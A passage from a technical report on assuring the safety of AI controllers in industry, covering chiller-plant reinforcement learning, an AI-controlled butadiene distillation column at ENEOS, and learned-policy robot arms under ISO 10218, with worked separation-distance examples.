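Action C has the lowest predicted temperature, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much. If α were 3, A would fail too, with a sum of 45.1°F, and the conventional controller would take over. With a higher α, the system is therefore more cautious but uses the AI less.

An α of 1 is fairly lenient. If the true errors followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, an action exactly at the edge of the filter would exceed the limit about 16% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because the standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. All ten networks are trained on the same data, so a faulty sensor can bias their predictions in the same way, leaving the standard deviation small even though the predictions are wrong.

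Searching through 100,000 actions adds to the problem. If the networks badly underestimate the temperature for 1 action in 1,000, the search includes 100 such actions. Some will pass the filter when they shouldn't. They may also rank highly, because a chiller generally uses less energy to produce warmer water. The energy penalty lowers the ranking of uncertain actions, but it doesn't help when all ten networks make the same error.

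### Guaranteed limits and predicted limits

BCOOLER had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The developers could guarantee only the limits on actions. If a chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42°F, the software can exclude every action that would set it higher. An engineer can check this by reading and testing ordinary code, without understanding the networks.

The guarantee covers only the command, so a chiller with a setpoint of 42°F may still produce warmer water if it is overloaded or broken. Whether the water temperature stays within a limit over the next few minutes also depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the equipment. Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to satisfy these temperature limits if its predictions are correct, and accepted a small number of violations. An assurance case should therefore treat limits on commands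 separately from limits on their effects. If staying below a certain temperature is essential for safety, the company needs a separate safeguard that measures the temperature and acts on it.

Where possible, engineers should guarantee that a system stays within a limit instead of relying on predictions to keep it there. Water that freezes inside a chiller, for example, can burst its tubes. At one of the two sites, BCOOLER could not set a chiller's target temperature below 40°F, which kept the target at least 8°F above freezing no matter what the networks predicted. A conventional freeze cut-out would still be necessary in case the chiller cooled the water below its target.

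Even a simple limit depends on correct data. While preparing for the tests, the developers found sensors whose units didn't match the constants in the limits. If a sensor reported 12°C and the software compared the number 12 with an upper limit of 45°F, the reading would pass, although the water was at about 54°F.

Luo and colleagues also describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F in the pipe, right at the limit. They present this as an improvement, which it is if the pipe sensor is correct. If the pipe sensor is the faulty one, the water is really at 47°F, and any check that uses that sensor will miss the violation. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would also produce water above the limit, at 47°F, until the networks learned the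 new relationship.

### Accurate predictions that ignored the action

Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely changed when the settings did. Most of the training data came from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules, so many settings never varied. A network could score well using only the weather and the building's load. Such a network was useless for control because it predicted nearly the same energy use for every candidate action.

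A model that accurately predicts past data may not predict what happens when someone changes a setting, because the data only covers the old way of running the plant. This matters for any company that wants to turn a predictive model into a controller.

The developers therefore tested how the networks responded to individual changes. For example, they might lower a chiller's setpoint by 0.5°F, keep everything else the same, and compare the predicted change in energy with what experts and past data suggested. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. They also stopped training on the conventional controller's data. They had about ten times as much of it, but BCOOLER's own data contained more varied actions.

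BCOOLER produced that variety partly by experimenting. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it favoured actions that looked promising but uncertain. These had to pass the same filter as the others. The model was retrained every day, so the one engineers had tested on Monday was no longer in control on Friday. Under TR 5469, daily retraining would be acceptable only if the company could show that the model had no effect, even indirectly, on any safety function.

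### Test results and manual adjustments

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with a similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

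| Saving | What the researchers measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (2016) | Cooling energy at one data centre | The same site with recommendations off |
| 12%, rising to about 30% (2018) | Electricity per ton of cooling at several data centres | Performance before AI control |
| 9% and 13% (2022) | Energy used by two chiller plants | A conventional controller on alternate days |

The 2022 savings are the smallest but the best supported, because the two controllers worked in similar conditions. Trane had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The savings were lower in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran close to full capacity. These conditions also leave the least room for error, and a three-month test can't cover a full year of them.

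BCOOLER stayed within the 24 limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both sometimes broke limits that were too tight, and the developers worked with Trane to correct those limits. At other times the limits contradicted each other, so no action was possible. The developers also relaxed some limits after seeing the conventional controller take useful actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take.

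Such changes are understandable, since the facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely. But changing a limit also changes the evidence for safety. For a comfort limit, it may be enough evidence that the old controller often exceeded it without complaints. For a limit that protects equipment or people, engineers should find out why it was set before changing it.

The system switched BCOOLER off automatically if it broke a limit by too much or failed to produce an action, and staff could also switch it off manually. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn AI control back on by hand, so the AI could not regain control until someone had looked at the problem.

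### Whether the data-centre controller uses reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a controller takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions lead to more reward over time. BCOOLER's reward was higher when the plant used less energy. Whether the controller in Google's own data centres also uses RL is disputed.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) and Data Centre Magazine both say that Google's cooling system uses reinforcement learning (RL). Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) counts the two building tests as RL, but not the data centres unless a public primary source confirms that they use RL rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao don't use the term. They describe neural networks that predict the results of possible actions and a system that selects the best one. The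 abstract of a DeepMind patent filed in 2017, listed on Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jim Gao*, describes much the same process.

The best evidence that Google's data-centre cooling controller uses RL comes from Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google. They write that their core RL algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres. The controller is therefore likely a form of RL, but this similarity doesn't quite confirm it, and Rawat still considered it unconfirmed in March 2026.

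The name matters less to an assessor than whether the controller keeps learning during operation and whether it deliberately tries uncertain actions. BCOOLER did both. Gamble and Gao say the data-centre controller improves with more data, but they don't say whether it deliberately tries such actions.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautions that reported savings may be little guide to what another site can achieve. Many operators remain wary of giving AI control. IEEE Spectrum reports that in a survey of more than 600 operators, about one in three would trust AI to control data-centre equipment and 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations. Most would let AI analyse sensor data and help with predictive maintenance, according to Uptime Institute (2025).

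### Missing safety evidence

The companies that developed these systems also evaluated them, mainly by measuring energy use. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report an independent safety assessment. An outside assessor could, for example, feed the controller false sensor readings, cut its connection to the cloud and check whether the local system rejects dangerous settings.

Gamble and Gao also don't report failure rates, including how often the local check rejected an action, the system went to its neutral state or operators intervened. Google presumably has enough records to estimate these rates, because several data centres had been running the system for months.

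The building tests were too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. BCOOLER controlled the two plants for about 90 days in total. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the tests would show with 95% confidence only that dangerous events occur less than about once a month. For comparison, IEC 61511 lets a company assume one dangerous failure every 11 years for an ordinary control system.

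The published work also barely covers hazards worse than lost service. If a data centre overheats, its servers may shut down and customers may lose access to their data, but people can usually leave the room. If a clinic loses cooling, some patients may be hard to move. A pump that starts on a command from the cloud could also injure a maintenance technician who hasn't isolated its power. The energy results provide no evidence about either risk, and a temperature limit wouldn't protect the technician.

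## Reinforcement learning in control of a distillation column

Control errors matter more in a chemical plant than in a data centre, because they can release flammable material. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber manufacturer, has used AI since 2022 to move two valves on a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system, supplied the AI. The rubber business belonged to JSR until April 2022, so early accounts name JSR as the operator.

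### Two valves that operators adjusted by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. In distillation, heat drives off the substances that boil most easily, and the rest collects as liquid at the bottom. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so a small disturbance can spoil the separation.

Some of the column's heat comes from steam, which costs money, and some comes from other processes' waste heat, which varies. Rain and sudden cold also disturb the column. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as little steam as possible. These aims conflict because using more waste heat saves steam but brings that heat's fluctuations into the column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted the two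 valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day.

The staff had tried to automate this with conventional control. PID, the standard industrial controller, compares a measurement with its target and corrects the difference. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to choose targets for PID controllers. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID copes poorly with several disturbances at once, and that APC copes poorly with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material.

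High-purity columns are also difficult to control because the strength of their response depends on how the inputs are combined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) describes a column that reacts strongly to some combinations and weakly to others. A controller gentle enough for the sensitive combinations may be too slow for the rest.

### What is published about FKDPP

Like BCOOLER, the building-cooling controller, the AI at Yokkaichi uses reinforcement learning. It learned by trial and error which valve movements earn the most reward, presumably those that keep the level steady and use little steam.

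Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), from one that trained robots. They presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a closely related algorithm, tested on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant. It splits the choice of action into smaller choices. Ten valves with ten positions each, for example, have ten billion combinations, but the program has only 100 positions to assess if it can treat each valve separately. It also uses a kernel method, which judges a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones.

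Both techniques are meant to reduce training. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that FKDPP needs about 30 learning trials on a simulator. Splitting the actions probably helps little at ENEOS, because two valves with ten positions each have only 100 combinations.

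Yokogawa's accounts of the project don't give the reward function, which an assessor would need to see. For instance, if the reward penalised the AI only when the level strayed more than 5% from its target, the AI would have no incentive to keep the level away from the edge of that band.

### From simulator to advice

The project began in August 2020 with a simulator. Training on the plant itself would have been dangerous because a controller that starts with random actions makes many mistakes. It would also need a prohibitive amount of data, according to *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020). In a simulator, engineers can repeat a disturbance as often as they like and see how the AI responds to a failed pump without damaging a real one.

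The results apply to the real column only as far as the simulator behaves like it. Yokogawa says that engineers built the plant model from design information, while Control Global says they used actual plant data. They may have used both, but a model built from design information alone could miss years of deposits in a heat exchanger. The simulator also needs to match the column's response times, not just its average temperatures. If the simulated level responds to a valve in one minute and the real level takes four, the AI may keep opening the valve before the real level responds, and open it too far.

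Engineers can check the simulator by feeding it recorded valve movements from a period they didn't use to build it, then comparing the simulated and measured levels. The period should include upsets as well as normal days. Even then, operators usually moved the valves in response to the weather or the level, so engineers may not be able to separate the effect of a valve from the effect of the rain in these records. Small deliberate valve changes on the plant would give better evidence.

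Rare conditions are the hardest to cover in training. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) uses a simulated column with 50 state variables. Even if each variable could only be low, normal or high, there would be about 7 × 10²³ combinations. The researchers therefore trained their controller from starting states in the typical operating region. This is practical, but it leaves out the unusual states in which a column is most likely to need protection. Thirty trials of FKDPP would include few rare upsets unless engineers added them deliberately.

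Engineers next compared the AI's proposed actions with past and live plant data. They checked whether control was stable, what the AI would have done when problems occurred, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. This review can expose an obviously bad action, such as closing a valve that should be opened given the current level. But, as with BCOOLER's training data, records of past operation can't show what an unfamiliar action would have done.

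For the next six months, the AI was prescriptive. Operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant day to day. At the old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would make about 17,500 decisions, so this stage could provide a lot of evidence about how the real column responds to the AI in ordinary conditions.

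But operators rejected the actions they disliked, so the trial couldn't show what those actions would have done. Entering the settings by hand also adds a delay, and a controller that is stable with a delay may behave differently without one. To judge whether the AI is fit for direct control, an assessor would want to know how many proposals the operators rejected and what the simulator predicted for each, but the published accounts don't include this information.

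### Direct control since 2022

The AI controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, or 840 hours, operators never took over and the column made no off-spec product. Before the run, ENEOS had set a target of at least 30 days, which makes the result more convincing than if the period had been selected afterwards. The run ended because annual maintenance was due. It showed that the whole loop of sensors, AI and valves could work continuously, but tested it only for five weeks in winter.

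In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Stopping it could have ruined the test, which required 30 days of uninterrupted AI control. Operators should be able to stop an AI without asking anyone, and a trial shouldn't count a cautious stop as a failure.

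The test continued for almost a year after the maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer. The longer test therefore covered seasonal weather and daily changes in the feedstock, which the first run could not.

It is less clear which model passed the test. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after staff modified the plant during the shutdown, and *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) says it needed no retraining. Yet Yokogawa's case study says that a new, even more stable version started in April 2022. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. But if the April version was new, the 35-day run is evidence about the earlier version, and there is less support for the claim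 that one model kept working after the plant was modified. An assurance case needs a record of which version ran on which dates.

In September 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report of the talk. Four years of use is good evidence of everyday reliability, including through maintenance shutdowns, but much weaker evidence of reliability in rare upsets. Even with no dangerous event in four years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such events would be about one every 16 months, and the count would restart with a new model version.

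### What the AI could move and what stayed outside it

The AI sets the openings of the two valves directly. Unlike BCOOLER, it has no conventional controller between it and the equipment to smooth out a bad command, so more depends on the limits programmed for it. Control Global reports that such limits exist but doesn't give their values. The limits should cover how fast a valve may move as well as how far, because a sudden change within the permitted range can still upset the column.

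Operators can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that presumably means manual adjustment, since conventional control never worked well enough. Operators made such adjustments about 100 times a day until 2022, but they may now be losing the skill this fallback depends on, as some students did in the life-support experiments. ENEOS also faces the retirement of experienced staff, so newer operators may never have controlled the column by hand for a full shift. They could practise on the project's simulator.

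The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed. Yokogawa's CENTUM control system also works with safety instrumented systems, emergency shutoff devices, and fire and gas protection. Before the AI took control, the plant's technical team checked the AI's connections to the safety and alarm systems, and the companies planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

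A DCS alarm and a separate shutdown system are different kinds of protection, and IEC 61511 limits the credit a company can claim for the DCS. According to Donepudi and colleagues, the AI runs on its own station and exchanges data with the DCS through a standard interface. If the station crashes, the DCS can keep working, but it has to detect the loss and alert the operators. Otherwise, the valves could stay at their last settings while the level drifts.

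Newer installations may be arranged differently. In *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), Yokogawa announced a version of CENTUM that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. A buyer should find out whether those functions share hardware with any interlocks the plant counts as protection.

### The 40% steam saving

ENEOS and Yokogawa say the AI cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement limits the comparison to steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". If a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour and 3 of them serve that purpose, a 40% cut saves 1.2 tonnes an hour, or 12% of the column's total. Donepudi and colleagues omit this qualification and report a 40% cut for the controlled column. The carbon dioxide figure is calculated from the steam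 saved, so it isn't a separate result.

The accounts also don't explain how the companies adjusted for weather, production or feedstock. Switching control daily, as in the BCOOLER tests, would be harder here because operators would have to go back to manual control every other day. Alternating weekly between AI and manual control for a few weeks in each season would still give a fairer comparison.

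The energy saving has no direct bearing on safety, but it does show what the AI is trying to achieve.

### Whether optimisation calls on the shutdown more often

A steadier process can stay further from its limits, which should trigger the shutdown less often. But a company can also use the steadiness to run closer to those limits. Yokogawa says that with conventional APC, smaller deviations allow a process to get closer to the limits of operating performance.

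Suppose a column has a high-level shutdown that acts when the liquid level reaches 80%, and its supply of waste heat fails twice a year. Each time, less liquid evaporates, and the level rises by 20 percentage points before any controller can stop it.

| Control | Normal level | Level after losing waste heat | Shutdowns a year from this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 42–58% | 62–78% | 0 |
| AI, same target | 45–55% | 65–75% | 0 |
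| AI, target raised to save steam | 60–70% | 80–90% | 2 |

In normal operation, the third arrangement looks as steady as the second and uses less steam. It is worse only when the waste heat fails. If the shutdown fails 1 time in 100, those two demands a year lead to about one accident every 50 years from a cause that previously led to none. IEC 61508's failures-per-demand measure applies only up to one demand a year, so the company would also have to reassess the shutdown.

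The AI can have this effect without a higher target. If it maximises the use of waste heat, the column depends more on the process that supplies the heat, and a fault in that process disturbs the column more. The published accounts don't show whether demands on the protection at Yokkaichi have risen or fallen. ENEOS could find out by comparing alarms, shutdowns and the closest approach to each limit before and after 2022. Staff hope to narrow the level band from 5% either side of the target to about 2%, which would increase the safety margin if the target stays the same.

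Sakura answers safety concerns by saying that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". This is a good answer if the shutdown works independently, because then even a very bad command from the AI ends in a lost batch or a stopped column. The shutdown needs its own level sensor and its own way to stop the flow or the heat. If it relies on one of the AI's two valves and that valve sticks, the same fault both causes the upset and disables the protection.

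The shutdown must also act fast enough to handle anything the AI can do. Its designers may have assumed that an operator would move one valve and then wait for the result, but a member of the production team says the AI can operate both valves at once, which a person can't do. Engineers should therefore repeat the hazard analysis with both valves moving together at their maximum permitted speed, including combinations of movements that no operator would choose. They also have to stop staff from bypassing a shutdown that trips too often.

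Stopping the column does not remove the flammable material inside, and restarting it carries its own risks. Unnecessary demands on the shutdown system are therefore worth avoiding, even if the system always works.

### Comparable plants and outside evaluation

Aramco and Yokogawa have gone further at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes a similar release, from simulation to a gradual rollout with the existing interlocks intact. Preliminary figures show that the unit uses 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. When several agents control a unit, engineers also have to test how their actions combine. One agent might reduce the heat while another reduces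 the amine flow, and although each change would be safe alone, together they could leave too much toxic hydrogen sulphide in the gas.

Evonik's AI for separating 1-butene, another distillation process, is still prescriptive. Operators review its recommendations before changing anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. A study by Evonik's researchers, published in a journal in October 2026, associated the system with an average 6% fall in daily steam use. The baselines differ too much to compare this with ENEOS's 40%, but the result shows that a plant can save energy while operators still approve changes. Evonik is developing a way to send the AI's results automatically to its control systems, which could eventually remove the need for their approval.

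Outside recognition of FKDPP has so far been mostly for innovation. A panel of engineers gave it a 2025 Vaaler Award, but Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) lists the award criteria as contribution to plant operations, novelty and breadth of application, with no separate criterion for safety.

Yokogawa checked the ENEOS model's reliability against Japanese government guidelines, presumably the same ones that cover pipe-wall forecasts. Leading figures in the project from both companies had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. Their expertise probably improved the work, but it doesn't replace an outside assessor. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi acknowledged a related gap and called for third-party guidelines on what suppliers may deliver and install.

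## Robot arms with learned behaviour near people

At Yokkaichi the AI moves valves on a closed column, and staff can usually keep their distance. A robot arm that shares space with workers can hit someone within a second. Most industrial arms repeat a path that an engineer programmed, but some now follow a *policy*, a learned model that computes the arm's next movement from camera images. Such an arm is autonomous AI because nobody approves each movement.

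### From camera images to motion

Suppose an arm has to sort metal brackets from a bin, and a worker types "put the small brackets in the left tray". A typical policy works in a loop:

1. Cameras above the bin and on the arm's wrist take pictures, which software cuts into patches and turns into lists of numbers.
2. The software also turns the words of the instruction into numbers and adds the current joint angles.
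3. A neural network processes all of this together and outputs a short sequence of movements, such as the next 50 targets for six joints and a gripper.
4. A conventional motor controller drives the joints to those targets. At 50 targets a second, the sequence lasts one second.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Developers usually train the network by imitation. People steer the arm through the task many times, and the training adjusts the network until the arm's movements resemble these demonstrations. Nobody writes explicit rules about brackets or fingers, so if no demonstration included a hand in the bin, the network has had no chance to learn to avoid one.

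An engineer can list every point on a programmed path, run it slowly and measure the space the arm sweeps through. A learned policy has no fixed path, because each new camera image can lead to a different movement. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Nobody can calculate in advance how the arm will move if, for example, a new shadow falls across the bin.

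Errors also build up. If the gripper stops a centimetre from where a demonstrator would have put it, the next camera image is slightly unfamiliar and the next movement is likely to be worse. If each step of a 100-step task has a 1% chance of taking the arm into an unfamiliar position, about 63% of runs will include at least one such step. Demonstrating how to recover from mistakes helps, but developers have to anticipate the mistakes first.

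The arm itself is much easier to bound. It can't reach beyond its own length whatever the network outputs, and separate equipment can limit its speed, working area and force.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for *integrators*, the companies that build a robot into a working installation. The US adopted the 2025 edition as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Canada planned to adopt it as CSA Z434, according to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*.

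ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 because only a whole application, including the workpieces and task program as well as the arm, can be shown to be safe for collaboration. ISO contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The integrator of a programmed arm knows which it will carry, but an arm with a learned policy might pick up the bolt when someone asks for the tissues, so the integrator has to assess every object within reach.

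*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. Integrators must now carry out the risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. They have to consider 22 kinds of task instead of 10, including software integration and disposal. They must also analyse the force, pressure and type of any contact with a person.

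The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes and specifies how reliable their safety functions must be. Machinery engineers often rate this reliability using performance levels (PLs), which run from a to e and are an alternative to SILs.

| Class | Robots | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| I | Arm of at most 10 kg, force of at most 50 N, speed of at most 250 mm/s | PL b or SIL 1 |
| II | All others | PL d or SIL 2 |

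The consultancy IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II. The required level applies to the safety function, so a learned policy doesn't need a rating as long as nobody relies on it to protect people.

### Working out a separation distance

In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. ISO covers the distance calculation in Annex L of Part 2, which is normative, meaning that an integrator who claims compliance must follow it. Most of the requirements for collaborative applications come from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms of that specification's formula:

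distance = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + robot's movement while braking + intrusion + measurement error

Intrusion is how far a hand or other body part can get before the sensor detects it. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
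|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and measurement error | Assumed allowance | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The third row divides by two because an arm that brakes evenly averages half its starting speed. Real arms may not brake evenly, so the integrator should measure the stopping distance.

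The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total distance, so a slow stop adds a lot to it. If the arm needed 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3, the distance would grow to 1.51 m.

The assumed walking speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values and constant deceleration, the required distance is about 0.35 m, but it would be 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s. Hands can also move faster than a person walks. Drives and Controls reports that ISO 13855:2024, a general standard for positioning safeguards, uses 2 m/s in some cases. That speed would raise the example's required distance from 1.09 m to 1.25 m.

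Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to find the fastest safe speed at a given distance, as Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) do in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. With the same braking force, reaction time and allowance as in the example, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Fastest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
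| 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 m/s |

Many installations use a simpler system. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field. When someone is in the outer field, the arm's speed depends on their distance, rising linearly from zero at the inner boundary to full speed at the outer one. If the boundaries were at 1.09 m and 2.09 m, the arm would run at half speed with a person 1.59 m away.

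The researchers also track where people stand and use the data to propose new zones. The data can reveal a protective field that stops the arm unnecessarily whenever someone uses a nearby walkway. It can't justify a shorter stopping distance, because the person at risk may be a visitor who enters the cell once a year.

### The cost of frequent stops

A cautious separation rule can slow a robot so much that it is of little use in a busy area. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm moving objects near a person for 15,000 seconds. Under the classical separation rule, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and finished 41 laps. Such a slowdown gives managers a strong reason to want the rule relaxed.

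The researchers tried to recover the lost time with a *control barrier function*. It predicts the smallest gap between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, using the person's acceleration as well as speed, then subtracts the minimum permitted gap to get a margin. The controller limits how fast this margin can shrink, in proportion to its size. With a factor of 10 per second, for example, a 10 cm margin may shrink at up to 1 m/s and a 1 cm margin at up to 0.1 m/s. If the controller can't find a safe movement, it brakes as hard as the motors allow.

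One version finished 994 laps but strayed far from its path to avoid the person, which could send an arm into a fixture. A second version could slow down as well as leave the path, and the researchers report that this cut the average deviation by 63% in simulation. Their results on a real arm work out to a reduction of about 51%.

Neither version used a learned policy, but the same kind of filter could check a policy's movement commands before they reach the motors. Parma and colleagues cite earlier work in which barrier functions corrected unsafe actions from reinforcement learning. Sensing is the weak point of their system, which tracked 18 points on the person's body with a camera and used radar as a second check on position. Camera-based body tracking generally relies on a neural network, so safety would again depend on a learned model. A laser scanner avoids this problem but reduces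 productivity to some extent.

### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy

The 1.09 m calculation needs no values from the policy. A safety-rated function limits the arm to 1 m/s, engineers measure the reaction and stopping times, and the scanner detects the person. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes external observer systems as doing the monitoring. If the policy drives the arm straight at someone, the safety controller still stops the arm, much as the runtime monitor on the compressor overrides a dangerous speed.

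The separation also compensates for the policy's slow reactions. If a policy completes each one-second action sequence before taking a new observation, a person could walk 1.6 m in that time.

However, the policy can affect the calculation through what the arm picks up. If the arm grasps a pipe that sticks out a metre beyond the gripper, the true gap may be a metre smaller than the distance measured to the arm. A heavy object can also make the arm take longer to stop. The integrator should therefore calculate the distance for the longest and heaviest objects within reach, with the arm in the position from which it stops most slowly. Hartmann and colleagues list stopping-time and stopping-distance limits among the new safety functions in Part 1, which would help if the load varies.

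An arm mounted on a moving base needs similar care. If the base travels at 0.5 m/s and the arm extends in the same direction at 1 m/s relative to the base, the gripper moves at 1.5 m/s. Manufacturers now have to explain to integrators how to apply the speed limit to such an arm, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

The computer running the policy also must not be able to change the safety settings. Part 1 now covers how to configure these settings, including the use of checksums, which are short codes calculated from the settings to reveal any change.

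### Force limits and sharp objects

Some tasks need a person and an arm closer together than separation monitoring allows. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it mild enough not to injure the person. Integrators distinguish *transient* contact, where the person can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, where the arm clamps part of the body against something. Clamping is more dangerous because the force continues. ISO gives limits for both in Annex M of Part 2. The annex is informative, but Part 2 also has a clause on verifying biomechanical limits.

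Speed strongly affects the energy of a collision. A 10 kg mass carries about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s and 5 joules at 1 m/s.

A force limit is adequate only for the contact object it was set for, because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. A 50 N push through a sponge with a contact area of 10 cm² creates a pressure of 5 N/cm², while the same push through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm² creates 500 N/cm². A policy that picks up the screwdriver instead of the sponge can therefore multiply the pressure by 100 without exceeding the force limit. The integrator can keep sharp tools out of the robot's reach, cover their edges, or switch to separation monitoring whenever the gripper is holding something.

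### Harm that the limits don't prevent

Even a stop that works as intended can cause a secondary accident. Suppose hard braking shakes a part loose while the arm is moving at 1 m/s, 1.2 m above the floor. The arm stops within 0.15 m, but the part travels about 0.5 m forward before it lands. In the worked example, the person may be 0.20 m from the arm by then, so the part could hit their legs or feet. A gripper that holds its load during a stop prevents most such accidents, and a screen can catch parts that still come loose.

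A wrong part can injure someone who was never near the robot. If the policy puts the wrong bracket into a brake assembly, the brake may fail months later on the road. Suppose the factory builds 1,000 assemblies a day, the policy makes this mistake in 0.5% of them, and a conventional check of weight and dimensions misses 1 wrong bracket in 50. The factory will then ship one faulty assembly every ten days on average. The integrator can reduce that rate by adding a second, different check or by making the two brackets impossible to interchange.

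The arm can also damage the process. If it leaves a part crooked in a press, the press may break its tool and throw fragments. An interlock with its own position sensor can keep the press open until the part is straight. Like the brake check, the interlock works even if no one knows why the policy made the mistake.

### The 2023 death at a South Korean packing plant

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was there to check the machine's sensors. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

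The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried an early report from Yonhap news agency that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish the worker from a box of peppers. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gave the same explanation in its headline. Readers could easily take this to mean that AI vision failed.

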